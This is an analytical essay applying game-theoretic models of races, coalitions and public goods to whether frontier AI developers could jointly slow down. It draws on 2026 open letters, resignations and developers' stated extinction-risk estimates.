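Assuming that both firms face the same harm, and know it, works in the other direction. Suppose that, with the example's parameters, one firm puts the hazard at 0.9 and the other at 0.4. The confident firm's estimate is below the lower cutoff of 0.5, so it would rather race whatever its rival does. The worried firm knows this. If it is slightly ahead, it gets 0.3396 by slowing until the other catches up and 0.3448 by racing, so it races. If the two are level, slowing helps even less, because the hazard depends on the frontier and the confident firm would keep advancing it. So the worried firm races too, even though it believes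 the race is very likely to end in disaster.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* has no such holdout, and in *Racing to Ruin* the rival that never stops is only a possibility that the other firm has to weigh. Neither model includes a government, but a tax or penalty that reduced what a firm earns from its own progress would lower α and both cutoffs. If α fell from 2 to 1.6 in the example, the lower cutoff would drop from 0.5 to 0.3. The firm that puts the hazard at 0.4 would then earn more by pacing alongside its rival than by racing against it, even though its estimate of the hazard had not changed.

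## What do developers' warnings of extinction show about their willingness to slow down?

The people who run AI companies have warned for years that their technology might kill everyone. If they mean it, they care about more than lost profits, and a coalition should be easier to form than in the two-firm model. Yet they have kept building it. Some observers conclude that the warnings are insincere, while others ask why people with such beliefs don't agree to stop.

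### What they have said

The best-known warning is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the non-profit Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed, as did two co-founders of xAI and the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. But the statement contains no request that anyone slow down. It also gives no probability, so someone could have signed it whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand or one in two.

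The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of slowing later.

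On 28 July the letter had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By early August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought SpaceX was the only developer conspicuously missing. He also relays a rough estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

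The comments that some signatories left beside their names show that they could sign without agreeing on much. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller developer, worried that many proposals for a pause would concentrate power in a few hands. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* highlights Danny Sawyer of Google, who warned that pacing could do more harm than good but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.

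The warnings became blunter in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and had signed the July letter. Coxon wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026).

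Other researchers had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings, but this time two senior people still at Anthropic agreed in public, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was speaking personally, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. Marks thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

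Many researchers in the field share these concerns. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, and at 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI.

### Is it an easy coordination problem?

In *An easy coordination problem?*, Katja Grace (2026) of AI Impacts observed in April that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity, yet are apparently giving in to the pressure to race. Grace asks what exactly is stopping them from coordinating. The post consists mostly of questions, but the argument behind them is fairly clear. It takes the leaders at their word that the danger is grave, which means they would gain from stopping together. They also have the means to arrange it, since they are rich, powerful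 and clever, and one of them is a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. They should therefore be able to coordinate, even if an ordinary person could not.

The claim about belief is the easiest to accept, but it supports less than Grace needs. Someone who sees a 10% chance of disaster still thinks it will probably be avoided, and these leaders expect enormous benefits if it is. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentions a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. To someone who thinks like this, a delay would also cause deaths. Whether a pause is worth it then depends on how much safer it would make AI, and a person can firmly believe in the danger while doubting that a pause would reduce it much.

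Altman has more or less conceded that AI developers would gain from pacing their work together, if not from pausing it. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes him as acknowledging that measures such as monitoring have "significant costs" and adding that "pacing will be well worth this cost".

The usual replies are that each company trusts its own caution most and fears that someone worse will win. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as understanding the risks well but racing because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. Anthropic has also argued that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society the wider deliberation it needs. These are good reasons not to stop alone, but Grace was asking why the companies don't stop together. The fear that someone worse will win counts against a joint stop only if some competitor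 will stay out of it or cheat.

A more serious obstacle is that each company may trust itself to be more careful than its rivals. All four leaders can believe that their company is the most careful, although at most one can be right. A company that believes it is both ahead and unusually careful loses something even from a joint stop, because less careful rivals could use the time to catch up. It would want the terms to preserve its lead, but its rivals would not.

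Grace's argument is weakest in its confidence about the means. Chief executives answer to investors, and in September both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to many more of them. Nolan reports that the companies' valuations could approach $2 trillion and exceed $1 trillion, respectively. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whom Grace does not list, has pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. Grace also asks whether China's leader won't talk to the executives, is beyond reason or incentives, or wants nothing they have. These are fair questions for anyone who treats a Chinese refusal as certain. But what China might want in return, such as limits on American military AI or access to advanced chips, would have to come from the US government. The executives would therefore need the support of the American president as well as the Chinese one, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement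 on safety* (2026) lists Donald Trump's resistance among the main obstacles to a slowdown.

The employees who signed the July letter disagreed about China too. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought coordination among American laboratories could be straightforward and that a geopolitical arms race was the greater threat. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, did not want the United States to slow while competitors advanced. Michael Thiessen of Google thought China had shown a desire to collaborate and that the United States should accept. Amodei responds to the concern about China by asking for only a modest slowdown. He argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, much as Cold War treaties capped missile numbers but left each side with its deterrent.

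Events since April have tested Grace's argument better than any of these replies have. In September the same four leaders endorsed a slower pace in what Berkowitz calls "nine startling hours." So the part of the problem that depended only on their willingness to agree with one another was about as easy as Grace supposed. But Grace also expected them to work out verification and policing, and to bring in whoever else was needed. The White House accord later that month still contained no limit on speed.

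### From a stated risk to a hazard rate

Hubinger's estimate can be compared with the hazard at which two profit-seeking firms would hold each other back. Suppose the chance of disaster over ten years is exactly 10%, and the hazard *h* is the same every year. The chance of getting through the decade is then exp(−10*h*) = 0.9, which gives

*h* = −ln(0.9)/10 = 0.0105 a year.

In the earlier two-firm example, pacing could not last unless the hazard was at least 0.5. If the unit of time is a year, Hubinger's figure is only slightly more than a fiftieth of that threshold, so two firms that accepted it and counted only their profits would race.

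The last column of this table shows how slowly profits would have to grow in a race for self-interest to sustain pacing instead, if safety research still keeps up with half of full speed:

| Chance of disaster within ten years | Hazard per year | Fastest yearly profit growth at which pacing could last |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.005 | 1% |
| 10% | 0.011 | 2% |
| 20% | 0.022 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.069 | 15% |
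| 90% | 0.230 | 58% |
| 99.3% | 0.500 | 172% |

The bottom row shows the earlier example, in which a race multiplies profits by about 2.7 a year. A firm growing that fast would keep racing unless it thought disaster within the decade was almost certain. The assumption that the risk is spread evenly makes little difference to this conclusion. Even if the whole 10% fell within a single year, the hazard that year would be 0.105, about a fifth of the cutoff.

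The comparison is crude, and in some ways it makes the firms look more reckless than they would be. Hubinger's estimate was "greater than" 10%, and it covered only the death of all humans. A much smaller disaster could also end a company's profits, for instance by provoking a government to shut it down, so the hazard to those profits must be higher. Hubinger may also have assumed that developers will take some precautions, in which case an all-out race would be more dangerous than the estimate implies. Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers do. The model partly allows for this, since its hazard applies only to firms that have gone past what safety research is ready for.

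Counting the lives at stake changes the result. Suppose the discount rate is still 3, as in the example, and *K* is what a leader would give up to prevent everyone's death, measured in years of the firm's current profit. If both firms race, the leader can expect profits worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.0105) = 0.497, less a loss of 0.0105*K*/(3 + 0.0105), or 0.0035*K*. If both firms pace, the profits are worth 0.4 and there is no disaster, so pacing together is better once *K* is more than about 28. For a firm that makes $10 billion a year, that is about $280 billion, or roughly $35 for each of the world's eight billion people.

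Hardly anyone values a human life at less than $35. Even that figure is too high, because the discount rate used counts a death a year from now as only a twentieth of a death today. So a leader who believed Hubinger's estimate and valued human life anywhere near as much as most people do would much prefer a joint slowdown to a race.

But the same leader might still refuse to slow down alone. Suppose the leader thinks the chance of extinction is 10% if their own company builds superintelligence first and 20% if a rival does. If both outcomes are equally likely, the overall risk is 15%. Dropping out would raise it to 20%, adding 400 million expected deaths. Without an agreement, the more this leader cares about human life, the stronger their reason to keep racing. But if a joint slowdown would cut the risk to 5%, the same concern gives them an even stronger reason to join one.

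### Belief, cheap talk and commercial strategy

One explanation of the warnings is that they are sincere. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed the July letter, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knows who signed meant it, and that critics may look for ulterior motives partly because the alternative is disturbing. The warnings could also be what economists call cheap talk, statements that carry no penalty for the speaker and commit them to nothing. Asking a government to prepare for a slowdown that nobody is yet proposing comes close to this. A third possibility is commercial strategy, because warning that a product might overpower humanity also advertises how powerful it is. Quartz read Amodei's January 2026 essay, with its repeated image of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", as partly a "positioning statement". Sacks's charge of regulatory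 capture is another version of this explanation.

These explanations may be true of different people in the same company. The commercial one explains the Coxon exchange poorly. Investors in a company about to list its shares do not want to hear from its own staff that it has no plan for controlling its main product, or that it has only, in Marks's words, "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". But Hubinger and Marks don't decide how fast Anthropic develops AI, so their candour is good evidence of what safety researchers there believe, but less so of what the company would agree to.

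A company's actions can be better evidence than its words that it is willing to slow down, if a company unwilling to do so would lose too much by imitating them. Admitting embedded evaluators is a modest signal. The offices, badges and laptops that ABC News describes cost very little, but an insincere company would risk having outsiders catch it. OpenAI appears to have given up more by deciding not to go public this year. But a few days before Amodei's essay, Nolan was already reporting that OpenAI's listing had slipped towards next year, so it may have given up less than it appeared to. OpenAI also lost some time by pausing training.

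Despite these acts, OpenAI and Anthropic have kept building, on a larger scale than anything they have done for safety. On 28 August, a month after endorsing the letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time. In November, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026).

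Even so, the spending is poor evidence about sincerity, because all three explanations predict it. A company would spend heavily whether it was only talking or sincerely feared losing to somebody worse. A company that slowed down could also still use much of the computing power to serve customers or do safety research. But the commitments do make it harder for Anthropic to keep a promise to slow down, because it must pay most of this money whether or not its models improve on schedule, and each new contract makes slowing down more expensive.

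Better evidence would come from how a company responded to an offer that bound its rivals equally and still required it to give something up. A sincere company should accept. A company that didn't mean its warnings would find problems with the details, and one with a commercial strategy would prefer rules that mainly hurt others. Policy positions that suit a company's business aren't enough to show which kind of company it is. In July, for example, Microsoft, Nvidia and many other firms published a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison notes that Anthropic, which keeps its own models closed, did not sign. It responded with a statement that warned of misuse and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of someone else's. Anthropic may well be right about the danger, but it would also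 gain from the crackdown.

Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement is better evidence of willingness to slow down. According to Willison, Anthropic produces about 80% of its code with its own AI, so the limit would restrict something the company does a lot. But proposing the limit requires little sacrifice until it has a chance of becoming law. A company that wanted to be believed sooner could negotiate computing contracts that let it cut its orders if a pacing agreement took effect. It could also include its leaders' estimates of the chance of extinction in investor documents, where a misleading statement can lead to lawsuits.

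### How a statement that binds nobody can help

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the July letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. The Center for AI Safety gave a similar reason for its one-sentence statement in 2023. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

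This matters because people in an assurance game have to predict one another. Suppose two leaders would each slow down if the other did, and each has privately learned this about the other but does not know that the other has learned it too. Each may then reason that the other still expects a race and will therefore race, and so decide to race as well. They race even though each knows that the other would rather not. A joint public statement can prevent this, because each leader sees the other's name beside their own and knows that the other sees it too. Jeff Klingner of Google hoped for this on a larger scale, writing that coordination becomes possible once people in China, in the United States and at the various laboratories all see that the rest want to slow down.

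It can be common knowledge which leaders signed a warning without being common knowledge which are willing to slow down. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival would really slow down, and needs to be more than 50% sure before slowing down itself, as in the earlier assurance game. Suppose also that a willing leader would sign a given statement 90% of the time. If an unwilling leader would sign it 60% of the time, because signing takes little effort, the signature of the rival's leader raises the developer's estimate only to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.42), or 39%, and the race continues. If an unwilling leader would sign only 20% of the time, the estimate rises to 66% and the developer slows down.

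A statement is more useful to a coalition if unwilling developers find it hard to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction, complained that the July letter was too soft. Readers could take its phrase about "emerging risks" to mean anything from hacking to human extinction. Mowshowitz thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, since a word like "stop" would have lost many signatories. Which wording is better depends on the audience. A long list of names probably impresses a government more, but a rival deciding whether to slow down would learn more from a shorter list under a stronger statement.

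To show that a company is willing to slow down, a warning would also have to be signed by the people who decide its pace. Employees' signatures wrongly predicted the chief executive's position at both Meta and SpaceX. Meta's chief scientist and dozens of its other employees signed the letter, but seven weeks later Zuckerberg was resisting a coordinated slowdown. Mowshowitz noticed SpaceX's absence from the letter, yet Musk was the first of the rival chief executives to tell Amodei that he was right.

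## How many developers must join?

A group of developers may be large enough for its members to gain from slowing down together and still break up, because each member would gain even more by leaving while the others continued to slow down. An answer must therefore include both the size at which a coalition becomes worthwhile for its members and the size at which it would last.

### The smallest group worth joining

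In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) studied choices in which each person either joins a group that restrains itself or stays out. One of his examples is a hockey player who told *Newsweek* that he didn't wear a helmet because the other players didn't, but that if the league made them, they would all wear one and nobody would mind.

Schelling extended the prisoner's dilemma to many players, each of whom does better the more the others cooperate. Schelling's *k* is the smallest number of players who can cooperate and do better than if nobody did, even though the rest free-ride. The free riders do better still, which those who cooperate may resent. If *k* equals the whole population, only a universal agreement is worth signing.

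Suppose there are five developers. Each one that slows down loses 2.5 but provides a benefit of 1 to every developer, including itself.

| Developers slowing | Each member gets | Each holdout gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 2.5 | – | 12.5 |

Here *k* is 3, because two members would lose by slowing and three would gain.

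Whether *k* changes when more companies enter the industry depends on the coalition's purpose. Schelling contrasts whalers who want a lighthouse with whalers who want to limit their catch. A lighthouse needs only enough contributors to cover its cost, and extra free riders do no harm. The success of a catch limit depends on how many whalers stay outside it, because if enough of them hunt freely, the rest cannot gain from restraint, however many they are. Shared safety research is like the lighthouse, while slowing down is more like the catch limit, since newcomers that race can undo what the members achieve. Even a coalition of every laboratory that existed when the 2023 open letter appeared would soon have faced a newcomer, xAI.

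A coalition can also be too large to attract imitators. If there were six developers in the example and three slowed, the other three would get 3 each without slowing, but 3.5 each if they all slowed too. If four slowed, the other two would already get 4 each and would have no reason to form their own pact. Similarly, if American companies slowed first, Chinese developers might have less to gain from following.

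### Whether the members would stay

A coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In the example with five developers, suppose that three are slowing and one leaves. If the other two continued, the leaver would get 2 instead of 0.5. But those two would each lose 0.5, so they would stop too, and the leaver would get nothing. Each of the three therefore has a reason to stay. A fourth member would have a reason to leave, because the other three would still gain from slowing and would continue, so it would get 3 instead of 1.5. The coalition therefore settles at exactly *k* members, and the five developers together gain 7.5 of a possible 12.5.

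Developers in this example either slow down or don't. The economist Scott Barrett let the amount of effort vary in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), which is about pollution treaties. No outside authority can enforce these treaties, so they last only if each country prefers to stay in. Barrett concluded that they can do little when many countries share the resource.

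FAO, the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, published a worked version of the model. There are *N* identical countries. If a country cuts its pollution by *q* and all the countries together cut theirs by *Q*, that country's net benefit is

*wQ* − *cq*²/2,

where *w* is the value to it of each unit cut by anyone, and *c* determines how quickly its own costs rise. A country acting alone cuts *w*/*c*. Signatories choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, so each of *m* signatories counts the benefit to all *m* and cuts *m* times as much.

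Now suppose one of the *m* leaves. It goes back to cutting *w*/*c*, which saves it (*m*² − 1)/2, measured in units of *w*²/*c*. The remaining members each cut somewhat less too, because they no longer count the leaver's benefit. Altogether the leaver loses benefits of 2(*m* − 1) in the same units. Leaving pays if

(*m*² − 1)/2 > 2(*m* − 1),

which simplifies to *m* > 3. The saving grows with the square of the coalition's size and the loss only in proportion to it, so at most three countries sign, however many share the problem.

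With ten countries, *w* = 10 and *c* = 0.25, the payoffs are:

| Signatories | Each signatory | Each outsider | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A member of a group of four gets 5,600 but would get 6,200 by leaving. The three that remain achieve about 12% of what full cooperation would add. By the same formulas, three signatories would achieve about 0.1% of the possible gain among a hundred countries, but 45% among five. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so Barrett's pessimism about large numbers applies much less to them than to the world's governments.

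The limit of three also depends on assuming that the countries are identical, that each unit cut is worth as much as the last, and that costs rise steadily. Under other benefit and cost functions in the FAO text, anywhere from none to all of the countries sign. But where many sign, they do so only because full cooperation would add little to what they would have done anyway.

Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* why cooperation is often hardest where it would achieve most. Each country can gain a lot by leaving a demanding treaty, so only a stiff penalty would keep it from leaving. But stiff penalties usually also hurt the countries that impose them, so nobody expects those countries to carry them out. Developers have the same difficulty. In the two-firm model, a firm can severely punish its rival for leaving the agreement by returning to racing, but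 when one of five developers leaves, the remaining four may prefer to keep most of their agreement.

### A race among five developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models an AI race with any number of firms. In every round, the firms share a market worth *b* in proportion to their speed. A safe firm moves at speed 1 and pays a cost *c* for its precautions. An unsafe firm pays nothing and moves at a faster speed *s*, but with probability *f* it gets caught and earns nothing that round. To keep the calculation simple, the paper assumes that either all the unsafe firms get caught or none do.

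If *m* of the *N* firms are safe and the rest are not, each safe firm earns

(1 − *f*)*b*/[*m* + *s*(*N* − *m*)] + *fb*/*m* − *c*,

and each unsafe firm earns

(1 − *f*)*sb*/[*m* + *s*(*N* − *m*)].

If every firm is safe, each earns *b*/*N* − *c*.

With five firms, *b* = 10, *c* = 0.5 and *s* = 1.5, each firm earns 10/5 − 0.5 = 1.5 if all are safe. A single holdout would earn (1 − *f*) × 15/5.5, or 2.73(1 − *f*), where *f* is its chance of being caught. If we leave out any disaster and any prize for winning the race, the holdout therefore joins only if *f* is above 0.45.

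Han and colleagues did not study coalitions, but their formulas show whether one of four would hold. Each of the four earns 1.32 + 0.68*f*. A member that left would be one of two unsafe firms and would earn 2.5(1 − *f*), so it stays if *f* is above 0.371. Four firms would then stay together without the fifth if the chance of being caught were between 0.371 and 0.45. Repeating the calculation for smaller groups gives:

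| Chance of being caught in a round | Firms in the stable coalition |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.20 to 0.29 | 2 |
| 0.29 to 0.37 | 3 |
| 0.37 to 0.45 | 4 |
| Above 0.45 | 5 |

Each additional member is harder to recruit than the one before. When the unsafe firms get caught, the safe ones divide the whole market, so each safe firm's share shrinks as more firms become safe. For the same reason, the members may not want the last holdout to join. If the chance of being caught is 0.4, each of four members earns 1.59, but only 1.5 once the fifth has joined. So far, the members benefit by taking customers from careless rivals and have no stake in whether those rivals are dangerous.

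Han and colleagues' full model adds a prize *B* for finishing the race, which takes *W* rounds at the safe speed. A lone unsafe firm finishes early and takes the whole prize, while five safe firms finish together and share it. A firm that is caught loses only that round's income, so once *B*/*W* is above 1.15, or about 12% of the market in a round, even certain detection would not persuade the last unsafe firm to join.

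The model also includes a probability *d* that an unsafe firm suffers a disaster and loses everything. When the prize is large enough to outweigh everything else, the last holdout joins only if *d* is above 1 − 1/(*Ns*), or 87% in this example.

In Han and colleagues' own analysis, firms tend to copy whichever firms earn more. With a large prize, *s* = 1.5 and *d* above 33%, firms would earn more if all were safe than if none were. But safe behaviour spreads only when *d* is above 78% with two firms and above 94% with five. Adding firms makes it more likely that at least one will be unsafe and take the prize. These percentages are based only on the firms' earnings, so a risk below 33% could still be far too high for everyone else.

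### When the holdout is in danger too

A country that leaves a climate treaty bears only a small part of the harm it adds, whereas an AI developer that causes a disaster could lose everything. In the example without a prize, even with only a 20% chance of being caught, the last holdout would still join if it thought racing carried more than a 31% risk of disaster.

Han and colleagues found that in long races, where income along the way matters more than the final prize, unsafe behaviour becomes more common if a disaster also ruins the safe firms. Precautions are worth less to a safe firm when a careless rival can still ruin it. In short races, this shared risk made little difference.

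Whether a self-interested firm joins depends on how much its own decision changes the danger. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a disaster that ruins all five firms if any of them races, no matter how many do, with the chance of being caught still at 0.2 and the prize left out. When two firms are safe, the risk is the same whether or not a third joins them, so the third does better by racing. It would expect to earn 0.92 that way and 0.75 by joining. But when four are safe, the fifth can remove the danger by joining. It would then expect to earn 1.5, compared with 1.09 from racing, so it joins.

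A coalition is then stable with two members or with all five, but not with three or four. All five firms prefer the universal agreement. In a case like this, a universal agreement would be easier to sustain than a coalition of three or four, although it might be harder to reach.

The calculation uses the holdout's own estimate of the risk, so a developer that put it at 5% would stay out even if all the others had joined.

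### Making each signature count

A minimum-participation clause can help the five firms get from two members to five. It makes an agreement take effect only once a stated number of parties, or parties with a stated share of the activity, have signed. If all five must sign, no firm risks being careful while others race, and each knows that refusing would leave it with about 0.9 instead of 1.5. The clause also avoids the deadlock of conditional commitments, because firms can sign before any of them slows down.

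A clause is less reliable when some of the parties would gain by going ahead without the rest. In the first example of this section, with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 2.5, each developer gets 2.5 if all five slow down. If one refuses, a clause requiring all five would leave everyone with nothing, but the other four can still get 1.5 each by dropping the clause and slowing anyway. The refuser then gets 4, so a developer that expects the others to drop the clause will refuse.

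Barrett makes a similar objection to theories in which countries never revise a treaty, pointing out that the parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals renegotiated it several times in ten years. A clause requiring three developers to join would be more believable, since two would lose by going ahead without a third. But the stable coalition would have three members even without the clause, so the clause would help it form without making it larger.

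The threshold also gives bargaining power to any party whose signature is essential. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States withdrew, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. If an AI agreement required every large American developer to join, Meta could currently block it. A threshold based on the share of computing power used to train frontier models would probably work better than a count of companies, because several small developers could satisfy a count while the largest one raced.

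Signing under a high threshold also reveals little about a developer's intentions. A company that expected the threshold never to be reached could sign for the publicity.

### Asking little of many or much of a few

A coalition can also attract more members by asking less of them. Barrett describes this as a choice between a "narrow but deep" treaty and a "broad but shallow" one. Everyone may join a shallow treaty, but each party then free rides by doing too little.

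For problems like climate change, Barrett prefers the broad treaty, because a given cut costs less in total when more countries share it. In the ten-country example, three signatories cut 120 units each while the other seven cut 40 each. All ten could achieve the same total benefit by cutting 62 each. A country that left this shallow agreement would gain only about 60 if the others carried on, so a small penalty would keep it in. Under full cooperation, in which each country cuts 400, a country would gain 16,200 by leaving.

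The White House accord is broad and shallow by industry standards, since it includes audits but doesn't limit the speed of development. Such an agreement can do some good if its benefits add up, with each audit making one more company a little safer.

A small slowdown by everyone may not add up in this way. Suppose safety research advances half as fast as capabilities do in an all-out race, as in the earlier two-firm example, and every developer slows by a tenth. The most capable models would still get ahead of what safety research can handle, only a little later. An agreement on speed has to slow developers enough to close that gap, which makes leaving it much more tempting.

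Developers can split their commitments across several agreements. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, proposed separate but linked treaties for individual gases, partly because strong trade restrictions to enforce a single treaty might not be credible. Similarly, all AI developers could agree to admit evaluators, and a smaller group could also accept limits on recursive self-improvement. Reluctant companies then couldn't weaken every commitment to a level they would accept.

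A small group might also influence companies outside it. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, put the race model on networks in which each firm competes only with those it is connected to. When a few firms had many more connections than the rest, unsafe behaviour became much rarer. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could change a whole industry by acting on a well-connected minority. When all firms had equal connections, the network made almost no difference. Frontier developers are closer to this second case because they all compete with one another. The result therefore gives more hope of influencing the many smaller AI companies around them than of persuading the last large developer that refuses to coordinate.

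### What happened when people played it out

The models assume that developers know their payoffs and calculate correctly. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) instead reports what people did in 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise, between September 2020 and July 2024. Each game usually had 8 to 12 players, who formed four teams. Two teams played governments, generally the United States and China, and two played technology companies. In each turn, which covered about two years, a team chose up to two policy actions and divided its research effort among projects, and it could keep either choice secret. A facilitator then decided what happened, often by rolling dice.

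Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that only a "few games" produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and that defections were common in those games. They don't give an exact count. After an agreement, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. Cheating was easier if the teams had put little effort into verification.

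The companies often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it in their own research. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players already knew about the risks. The games that went well almost always involved coordination, usually imposed by governments.

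These results are poor evidence of how often real agreements would form or fail. The three facilitators had also designed the game. They wrote the paper with a fourth author, who led them in comparing their recollections. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They had also set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, which shaped some of the results. Asking players in secret whether they want to cheat may also give them the idea.

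The players differed from real executives in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Most groups came from Europe or North America and had an interest in AI, and five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. Such people might be unusually willing to cooperate. But losing a game has no real consequences, so players might also take more risks than executives would. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when the others could no longer retaliate. Real developers do not know which turn will be the last, so they have more reason to worry that a rival they betray will retaliate.

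## Which safety measures work when only some developers adopt them?

If four out of five developers cooperate, they might get most of the benefit of one safety measure and almost none of the benefit of another, depending on how the developers' efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount of a public good (something everyone enjoys, whether or not they contribute) sometimes depends only on the largest contribution and sometimes only on the smallest. Economists had traditionally assumed that it was the sum of all contributions.

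Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates this with a city under attack. The city's safety may depend on the total work that the builders put into its wall. If the attackers will climb over at the lowest point, safety depends on the weakest effort. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, it depends on the best effort.

Suppose developers A, B and C can each buy units of safety at a price of 1, and safety depends on the total they buy. When the total is *F*, one more unit is worth 8/*F* to A, 6/*F* to B and 1/*F* to C, which thinks the danger is remote. Each stops buying when another unit is no longer worth its price, so A wants a total of 8 units, B wants 6 and C wants 1. A coalition of A and B counts the benefit to both and wants 14, while all three together want 15. But if safety depends on the developer that buys the least, all three must buy a unit to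 raise the level by one. That costs 3, so the best level for the group is 15/3 = 5.

| What counts | No agreement | A and B agree | All three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | 8 | 14 | 15 |
| Best effort | 6 or 8 | 14 | 15 |
| Weakest effort | 1 | 1 | 5 |

A and B can do nearly everything without C if safety depends on the developers' total effort or on the best single effort. But if it depends on the weakest effort, their agreement achieves nothing, because C's effort stays at 1. They would do better to pay C to raise it. Going from 1 to 5 would leave C about 2.4 worse off before any payment, while A and B would gain about 14.5 between them.

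An advantage of weakest-link measures is that nobody can free ride on them, because a developer that cuts its own effort also cuts its own protection. Hirshleifer concluded that people fall further short of the ideal amount when the best effort determines the outcome than when the weakest does, because each would rather leave the work to someone else. (This is why the table has "6 or 8". If B has already provided 6 units, A will make do with those.) Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in experiments.

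A weakest-link measure among like-minded developers resembles an assurance game, in which each will be careful if the others are. But Varian shows that when people differ, the one with the least to gain relative to the cost sets the level of safety, and adding more people tends to lower it. AI developers disagree widely about the danger, so safety under such a measure depends heavily on the least worried of them.

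### Inventions, accidents and misuse

A new method for aligning AI depends on the best single effort, because one inventor willing to publish it is enough. Anthropic has released two testing tools as open source, according to its *Alignment Science Blog*. Petri uses AI agents to create test situations for other models, and Bloom generates tests for a chosen behaviour. Any developer can use them, including one that is unwilling to coordinate on safety.

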